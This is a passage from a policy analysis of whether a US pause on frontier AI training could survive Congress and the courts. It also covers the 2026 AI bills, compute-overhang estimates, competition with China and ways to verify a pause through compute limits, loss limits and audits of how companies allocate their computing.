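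## Would Congress undo a pause, or make it last?

If a future president found a lawful way to halt private frontier training, Congress could still reverse the order, but the president would start from a much stronger position than Carter did. Carter needed Congress to stop funding the Clinch River reactor, while this president would only need Congress to do nothing.

### Half of Congress or two-thirds

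Lifting a lawful pause against the president's wishes would take a new law, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber. The reactor's supporters never had that many. In September 1977 the House voted 246–162 to keep the project, 26 votes short of the 272 needed for an override. In the Senate that July, supporters had 49 of 87 votes and would have needed 58. Majorities of this size were enough to fund a reactor but not to repeal a presidential order over Carter's veto.

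If every member votes, a president can sustain a veto with the support of either 146 of the 435 House members or 34 of the 100 senators. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so a narrow majority against the pause might never get a bill to the president. Since 1789, Congress has overridden only about 7 percent of the vetoes it had a chance to override. That figure slightly overstates how well presidents can withstand opposition in Congress, because they avoid vetoes they expect to be overridden.

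Congress has tried to undo other actions that presidents took alone, with mixed results. In February 2019 Trump declared a national emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, even though his own party controlled the Senate. He vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override him, 248–181, fell 38 votes short. In 1980 Carter put a fee on imported oil that would have added about ten cents to a gallon of gasoline. Congress attached a repeal to a bill raising the federal debt limit. Although Democrats held both chambers, they overrode his veto by 335–34 in the House and 68–10 in the Senate.

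Nearly every voter would have paid the oil fee, and 1980 was an election year. Most people would not have noticed any cost from the border emergency, so members of Congress mostly voted with their party. A frontier pause would probably resemble the border emergency at first, since people could keep using existing AI models. It might become more like the oil fee if it caused a slump in share prices that hurt people's savings.

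The veto would equally protect a president who refused to pause. Members of Congress who want a pause must pass a law, and Trump can veto their bills until his term ends in January 2029. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, but they would need many Republican votes to override a veto.

### Ways round a veto

Opponents of a pause could attach its repeal to a bill the president badly wanted. Carter signed the 1978 spending bill that kept the Clinch River reactor project going, and George H. W. Bush accepted limits on nuclear testing in 1992 to get money for a particle accelerator. The obvious choices today are the annual defence bill and the spending bills that keep federal agencies open. If a majority in either chamber refused to pass a spending bill without the repeal, and the president refused to sign one with it, each side would try to blame the other for the shutdown.

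This tactic has already failed once on AI. In 2025 Republican leaders tried to use Trump's main budget bill to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, as much of the industry wanted. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. As with Clinch River in 1983, senators could vote on the item separately, and very few would defend it in public.

Congress could also leave the pause in place but forbid the Commerce Department to spend any money enforcing it that year. It could do this with an appropriations rider, a policy condition in a spending law. Since 2014 a rider of this kind has stopped the Justice Department from interfering with state medical marijuana laws. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that the department could not prosecute people who obeyed those state laws while the rider was in force. But the judges warned that the drug remained illegal under federal law, and that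 if Congress restored the money, prosecutors could charge people for what they had done up to five years earlier.

An AI company would face the same risk. It could start a training run under the rider, but its lawyers would have to tell investors that the run was still illegal and that the protection expired every year. A company about to spend billions of dollars might be less willing to accept those terms than a small marijuana grower.

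Riders would have a different effect if the law required a licence for each new model. If Congress defunded the agency that issues the licences, nobody could approve new models, so the halt would last longer.

Opponents in Congress may find it simplest to wait for the next election, since a new president could cancel a pause as easily as Trump revoked most of Biden's executive orders. A pause that an agency issued as a formal rule would take longer to withdraw, but the Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets a new Congress cancel rules from the last months of the previous administration by simple majority in both chambers, with no need for 60 votes in the Senate. The new president would then sign the cancellation, and the agency could never issue a rule that was "substantially the same" unless Congress passed a law allowing it. Republicans used this procedure on 14 of Obama's late rules in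 2017. A president who wanted a pause to last should therefore order it early in the term.

### Where Trump and Congress stand

The president and Congress have roughly swapped the positions they held in 1977, though Congress as a whole has not asked for a pause.

Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said that whoever wins superintelligence "wins" and that the United States was far ahead of China, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that his resistance to oversight puts him at odds with the heads of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI.

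Trump has still shifted his position somewhat. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the administration after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. Until then, officials had spent months dismissing the idea that AI threatened national security. Trump called off a mild executive order in May, signed a slightly weaker one in June, and on 29 September signed an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia.

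The accord made promises about safety but set no dates, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). On 3 December the companies agreed with a White House task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, that each would hire an outside auditor and form an internal monitoring team by the end of the year. They also set dates in January for control standards and reviews by their boards, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). None of these steps limits training. The accord is nonbinding, according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and a company that misses a date faces no penalty.

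Congressional leaders have avoided taking a position by not holding votes. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing the leadership for a vote on their AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce a third Senate proposal, an AI "kill switch". Senators said that none of the bills was moving (Stanciuc 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix 2026) also found little agreement on what Congress should do.

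Most of these proposals would regulate AI without pausing it. For example, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but also override state AI laws. The clearest demand for a pause comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus.

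Members who want a pause can also add it to must-pass bills over Trump's objections, as Congress did to Bush with the 1992 limits on nuclear testing. Democratic leaders will decide from January which AI provisions go into those bills.

### What the 2026 bills could halt

Four bills would let the government halt some part of frontier AI, and none had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The fourth, from Sanders and Casar, would stop development directly.

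| Bill | What it could halt | Who would decide | How a halt would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | All advanced AI development for a time, and superintelligence permanently | Congress, in the law itself | The pause ends once a new department has rules and reviews in place, but the ban has no end date |
| SAFE AI Act | Use of a dangerous model, or growth in capabilities beyond a set limit | The commerce secretary and a federal AI testing centre | Officials clear the model or relax the limit |
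| MONITOR Act | Release of any advanced model that lacks approval | The new regulator | The regulator approves the model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | A model the government considers dangerous | The new regulator | Officials lift the block |

Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* goes furthest. It would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, which it defines as either a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one capable of planning and carrying out the "disempowerment of humanity". A person who tried to evade the ban or the pause could spend up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

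The bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written clear rules. Developers would then submit their plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before releasing a model to the public. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI.

The length of this pause would depend heavily on the president, who has to nominate a secretary and whose administration has to hire staff and issue the rules. A president who wanted the pause to continue could do these things slowly, while one who wanted it to end could fill the department with sympathetic officials and publish lenient rules within months. Congress would also have to fund the work. But inaction would prolong the pause, whereas under present law it lets training continue. Sanders had also proposed a pause that would continue by default in a March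 bill, which the U.S. Senate printed as *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026). That moratorium would last until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even within the company. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

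The draft would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to stay within limits on how quickly capabilities grow or on the inputs used to develop models, presumably including chips and computing operations. The center could require human oversight too, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

These clauses would help a president who wanted a frontier pause, because they would supply at least some of the clear authority that courts are likely to demand after the tariff ruling. But most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The emergency power to stop a model would begin almost at once, but it is much narrower. Jacobs described it as applying to models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep.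 Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A president could hardly use it to stop every company from training models that do not yet exist.

Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require federal approval before the release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say it would make official what the Trump administration already does through informal pressure. AI companies would be in roughly the position of Barnwell's owners, who could build their plant but not open it. A regulator that stopped issuing approvals could keep new models off the market for years without formally refusing any. The companies could still train models and sue over the delay.

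The FRONTIER Act has changed most. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, that version would have let a cabinet secretary suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. It would also have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models.

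Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking. Allowing states to go further may please safety advocates, but it seems to be why the bill lost its Republican sponsor. Only the SAFE AI Act now has support from both parties, with one Republican backing it.

Except for the Sanders–Casar bill, these proposals would let officials order a halt but not require one. Trump's appointees would probably use that power sparingly. A successor who favoured a pause could order one under the SAFE AI Act with much less risk of the courts blocking it, but the president after that could relax the limits without asking Congress. A pause that Congress wrote into the law itself would last longer, because 41 senators could block its repeal.

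### The case against a pause by law

Some people who want strict regulation oppose the Sanders–Casar bill. They criticize what it would ban and how long the ban would last, and they question whether other countries would do the same.

*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill punishes people for what a system might do, not for any harm it has done. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, funding, deploying or even possessing a system with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, including the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it.

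The sponsors' own press release said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and get round restrictions to hack into computers. Both are traits the bill lists. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw products the leading companies already have. The bill's criminal penalties would also apply to recklessness, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to break the law.

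This criticism is largely right, and it matters for how long a pause would last. A law that took away existing AI models would immediately affect a huge number of users and businesses, and Congress would soon hear from them. The definition of superintelligence has a similar problem, since current models already match people at a broad range of tasks and the ban on superintelligence is permanent.

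Better drafting could fix much of this. Congress could set a threshold above the models now on sale, as the 2023 open letter did when it named GPT-4. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. He told an interviewer in November that some Republicans might support it. Even this bill would need a careful definition. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was contributing to the research. If the bill banned AI from helping with AI research at all, enforcing it would require the leading companies to change how they already work.

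Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for a federal AI agency, opposes a permanent ban by one country. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he accepts that the United States may need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, until people better understand how to regulate and control AI. *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026), published by the conservative site Townhall, argues for regulation and better security instead of any ban.

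Competition with China is the hardest objection to answer by redrafting. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones did not, the United States would give up its lead without making superintelligence much less likely. Trump makes this argument in terms of winning, but some people who fear AI make it too. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but declined to endorse their ban. He wants an enforceable agreement between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

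Casar acknowledges that people in the industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an agreement with other countries. The bill would require the new department to seek such agreements, and Sanders has urged Trump to negotiate with Xi, but the pause would begin whether or not China agreed. Carter took the same risk when he gave up reprocessing at home, and the other governments with large nuclear programmes mostly carried on with it. A pause with a fixed end date, renewable if China joined, would risk less. But Congress could also drop it more easily, since opponents could let it expire.

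### Who would ask for training to resume?

AI companies are much less united about a pause than the utilities and manufacturers were about Clinch River. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies would also stop, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. Amodei said the next month that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. A safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who was speaking for himself, went further and endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill.

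Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, was glad that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation", but they may want weaker regulation than he does. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it harder than it is now to block a dangerous model. A company that writes such a bill would probably not defend a long compulsory pause, whatever its chief executive has said about slowing down.

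The industry's political money is divided too. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its founding donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both sides backed Democrats and Republicans, so the Democrats' victory in November does not show which side spent its money better. Hashim and colleagues expect spending on the 2028 election to be far higher.

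Brockman's position shows how hard it is to tell where the companies stand. By December 2026 he and Altman were calling for standards to keep people "in control of the future", although he had helped to start the main committee against strict rules. Both positions may be sincere, since a company can want one set of national rules and still oppose stricter ones that states propose. But members of Congress who look only at the donations would expect OpenAI to oppose a pause.

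Nvidia would have more reason than most to want a pause lifted, because each new generation of models needs more of its chips. But it is poorly placed to ask Congress for favours now. In early December, members of both parties attacked its chief executive, Jensen Huang, at hearings about chips that had allegedly reached China through a customer, and more hearings are likely.

Members from the places where AI companies and data centres are concentrated have not acted as Tennessee's delegation did over Clinch River. Schiff, who represents the state where most of the leading companies have their headquarters, wants to require them to get licences. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was an original sponsor of the FRONTIER Act. His district includes Loudoun County, which has the largest cluster of data centres in the world and gets more than a third of its general revenue from them.

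A licensing law would let the industry keep growing, so these members have not yet had to choose between safety and local income. A frontier pause might not force that choice either, at least at first, because Loudoun would keep collecting tax on the buildings and equipment already there. The losses would fall mainly on places where companies had planned large new training sites and begun hiring construction workers. Most jobs at a data centre disappear once it is built, so a halt during construction would hurt local workers more than a halt afterwards.

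Many people who live near proposed data centres would welcome Sanders's moratorium on construction. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows local opposition, found that opponents had blocked $18 billion of American projects by March 2025 and delayed another $46 billion. Residents usually complain about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of farmland. A cap on training would do little for those who live beside a data centre that is already running.

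National opinion also favours restraint. A poll for *Transformer*, the newsletter in which Hashim and colleagues write, found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, reported that 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. Only 5 percent wanted fast development without regulation. The institute chose the questions, but the gap is too wide for wording alone to explain.

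The people who answered these polls had not lived through a pause. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has already argued that his party should respond to voters' worries with safeguards that still let the country move quickly. During a pause, that argument would become more persuasive if investment fell or a Chinese company released a better model than any American one.

Pressure to resume would therefore probably start low and grow. Companies with the best models might tolerate a short pause, since they could keep selling those models without paying to train replacements, and their rivals couldn't catch up. They would lose patience if Chinese developers kept training. Hassabis and Amodei offered to slow down only if others did, so they could then justify withdrawing their support just when opponents of the pause in Congress were looking for votes.

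## Would a pause that was later reversed still buy time?

Carter's suspension of the Clinch River licence set the reactor back by about four and a half years, and Reagan could not recover that time when he revived the project. A pause on frontier AI, once reversed, might cause a much shorter delay because an AI company, unlike a stalled reactor project, would keep its chips, researchers and existing model weights. Unless the pause forbade it, the researchers could also develop better training methods and use them as soon as training resumed.

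### The catch-up argument

Many writers on AI call this problem compute overhang. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, explains it with an imaginary five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities. Chips would keep improving during the ban. When it ended, developers could train with far more computation than anyone had used before, and capabilities would rise very fast, perhaps in a single leap, until they returned to their old trend. Dangerous models would then arrive about as early as they would have without the ban, and the world would have less experience with the models in between.

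In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts compares two simplified pictures of progress. In the first, developers return to the curve progress would have followed without a pause as soon as they may train again. In the second, progress resumes at the old rate from where it stopped, so a two-year pause delays every later model by two years. AI Impacts expects the truth to lie in between.

A leap also requires the pause to end suddenly, as one that rests on an executive order easily could. If officials instead raised the permitted level in steps, companies would have to catch up gradually.

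### A two-year pause in numbers

The size of the leap depends partly on how fast training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models have gained about 0.55 units a year.

Ho and colleagues then separated the effect of more computation from the effect of better algorithms, using this equation:

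C = k ln F + b

Here C is a model's capability and F is the number of computing operations used to train it. The constant k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the training method. They estimated k at 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained several sizes of each generation in the same way. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

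Better algorithms thus account for about 0.3 of the 0.55 units gained each year, which leaves about 0.25 for larger training runs.

Suppose a two-year pause stops every company from training a model more capable than today's best. Without the pause, the capability of the best model would have risen by 1.1 units, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The table shows how much of that gain the first model after the pause would recover if companies caught up as fully as they could.

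| What the pause halts | Gain in the first model afterwards | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 1.1 units | Almost none |
| Training and chip purchases | 0.6 units | About 11 months |
| Training and research on algorithms | 0.5 units | About 13 months |
| All three | None | 2 years |

In the second row, the first training run after the pause uses no more computation than the last one before it, but two years of better algorithms add 0.6 units. The model falls 0.5 units, or about 11 months of normal progress, short of the old trend. Companies could shorten this delay by buying chips quickly once the pause ended, if manufacturers had enough to sell.

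The first row may understate how much time a pause on training alone would buy, because companies have been enlarging their training runs faster than their stocks of chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's computing stock grew about 2.2-fold a year, while training runs grew about fivefold. If the first run after the pause grew only as much as the stock of chips, the lasting delay would be about five months.

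All these figures are rough. Ho and colleagues' estimates of algorithmic progress without extra computation range from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so with chip purchases frozen, the lasting delay could be between two and 20 months. They also found that the pace of overall progress nearly doubled in April 2024, to about 0.69 units a year. At that rate, the leap after a pause on training alone would be 1.4 units.

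There are good reasons to doubt that companies could catch up completely. AI Impacts points out that companies learn from each large training run, so a huge run goes better if they have recently completed a fairly large one. A pause would interrupt this learning and the flow of new models, which bring in revenue, attract researchers and help with research.

Researchers might also find fewer improvements if they could not test them in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones. Ho and colleagues measured sixfold progress while training runs were growing, so progress would probably be slower during a pause.

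There is little historical evidence that technologies catch up in this way. Heninger looked for examples and found only a partial one, in land speed records. A commenter on Heninger's article suggested the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, after which the American fleet grew enormously. Heninger found the data on fleet sizes too unreliable to use, and the Second World War is a more obvious reason for the growth.

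### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei said the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

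The delay may barely change when dangerous capabilities arrive. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the group's model predicts a delay of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

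Restrictions on research look more effective in the same group's forecasts. Amodei has proposed requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help develop later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

Using the AI Futures Project's latest model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. They consider this disappointing, since companies would continue their research with only slightly older models. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that companies could gain about a year by limiting research on new capabilities to 15 percent of their computing from January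 2027.

These estimates are not independent, because they all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. But like the worked example, they indicate that a pause on training alone achieves little if research continues.

### What the time could be used for

Even a pause that barely delayed later models could have lasting benefits. If a company used the time to protect its weights from theft, the weights would still be safer after the pause ended. Researchers would keep any better methods they had found for testing models. Congress could also use the time to put a new law into effect. For example, a two-year pause that began when the SAFE AI Act passed would outlast the 18 months before most of the act's measures took effect.

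People who want to slow AI down disagree about how much time safety research needs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for slower progress so that work on preventing risks can keep up, and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, because nobody is close to knowing with confidence how to align a superintelligent system. If Lifland is right, a two-year pause would help mainly by giving governments time to arrange a longer one.

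Extra safety research might also help without any pause. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. In one version, development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving computing from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts that chance to 51 percent without delaying any new capability. The best policy Gan tested that also slowed capability research came within one percentage point of that figure. Gan chose the starting probabilities, so these results do not measure the real danger, but they suggest that a pause without additional safety work could lose much of its value.

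The leap at the end could undo some of the benefit. AI Impacts argues that time is most valuable shortly before models become very dangerous, when researchers can study systems similar to the ones they worry about. A company that leapt 1.1 units in a single training run would skip many of those systems.

*Against "Argument from Overhang Risk"* replies that this objection holds only if the dangerous level falls within the leap, companies recover most of the progress they missed, and what researchers learn from weaker models still applies to dangerous ones. The last assumption is the most disputed. Skipping a few weaker models matters little if researchers would learn little from them about dangerous ones. But if they would learn a lot, the limit should rise gradually at the end of a pause, with researchers testing the models at each step.

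### What if only the United States stopped?

Chinese developers are close behind American ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculated that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a larger gap in cybersecurity. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. The true lead may be longer than comparisons of public models suggest, because the leading American companies have stronger unreleased models.

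If American companies stopped and Chinese ones continued at their present pace, a three-month American lead would disappear in three months, and after two years Chinese models would be 21 months ahead. Chinese progress might slow, since any developers there that distil American models would have no new ones to learn from. Foreign breeder programmes did the United States little harm after 1977 because breeders turned out to be uneconomic, but a foreign lead in AI could matter a great deal.

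The catch-up argument weakens this objection somewhat. AI Impacts notes that the speed of catching up determines both how much time a pause buys and how much of its lead a company loses by pausing. If American companies could return to their old trend almost at once, they would lose their lead only temporarily, but the pause would buy little time. A slower return would mean more time bought and more of their lead lost. Opponents of a pause therefore cannot fully rely on both the objection that it would buy little time and the objection that American companies would lose their lead.

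Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the more important American advantage is in computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. If so, the United States could slow its research, spend more of its computing power on safety and still keep pace with China.

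This is a better argument for a slowdown than for a long halt. A company 21 months behind its Chinese rivals would need almost two years to catch up, even if it moved 1.9 times as fast. It might need longer, because the rivals would have better AI models to help with their research.

Lifland nevertheless wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. The United States has a lead measured in months, so it could probably stay ahead through a short halt to open negotiations, but a two-year halt would be very risky without China's agreement.

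### Why a limit on computation would leak

To enforce a pause, officials would need a way to tell which training runs it covered. The usual measure is the number of computing operations, which a company can estimate before training begins.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Biden's 2023 order would now miss many strong models. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less computation than that, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. If algorithms kept improving sixfold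 a year, they would offset this tenfold reduction in about 15 months.

A two-year pause with a fixed limit on computation would have the same problem. Companies could keep training better models without exceeding the limit. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, those models would gain about 0.6 units, more than half of normal progress. To hold capabilities steady, officials would have to lower the limit from 10²⁶ operations to about 3 × 10²⁴ over the two years.

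Lower limits are harder to enforce because smaller training runs are easier to hide. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform 10²² operations in about a week. At that rate, a ten-week run of 10²⁶ operations would need 16,000 chips, while one of 3 × 10²⁴ would need fewer than 500. The proposed treaty would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor it from 10²² upwards. It would also restrict research on algorithms, since better algorithms would otherwise make the limit less effective every year.

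Anthropic's disclosure led some people to doubt whether governments could enforce such a treaty. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant worried that developers might soon train dangerous models on computers too small for inspectors to notice. Another, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, and guessed that Fable 5 had used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If that guess is right, a limit of 10²⁶ would still have covered one of the strongest models of 2026, but better algorithms would soon let a company match that model with fewer operations.

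### Other ways to check a pause

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limiting pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of computation. Each company would agree not to go below a certain loss until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Better pretraining methods lower the loss just as extra computation does, so this limit would be harder to get around than a fixed limit on computation.

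Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but warns that a limit based on loss has drawbacks. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. A company could therefore stop pretraining at the agreed limit and still make the model much more capable.

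Officials could also test capabilities directly. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests combining test scores into an index and keeping some tests private so that companies cannot prepare for them. But testers can measure a model only once it exists, which is too late if training it is dangerous. An index would be more useful for noticing that a pause was failing. In simulations, Ho and colleagues usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but their method also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of simulations with no acceleration.

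To enforce any limit on training or research, inspectors would need to know what companies were doing with their chips. Otherwise, Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, a company could obey the rules on the computers inspectors watched and break them on others. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, each company would log all its computing work, sort it by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the records. In their example, a company that devotes 64 percent of its computing to capability research would cut that share to 19 percent and use most of the difference to serve customers.

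Anthropic has published some figures on its own computing in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and has begun to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems.

In the full version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen argue that ordinary audits would not be enough to verify a slowdown. They believe stronger checks could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat. Their main worries include companies using another firm's computers and passing off capability research as something else. They recommend that companies eventually include the figures in their financial disclosures, so that companies would be legally liable for false reports.
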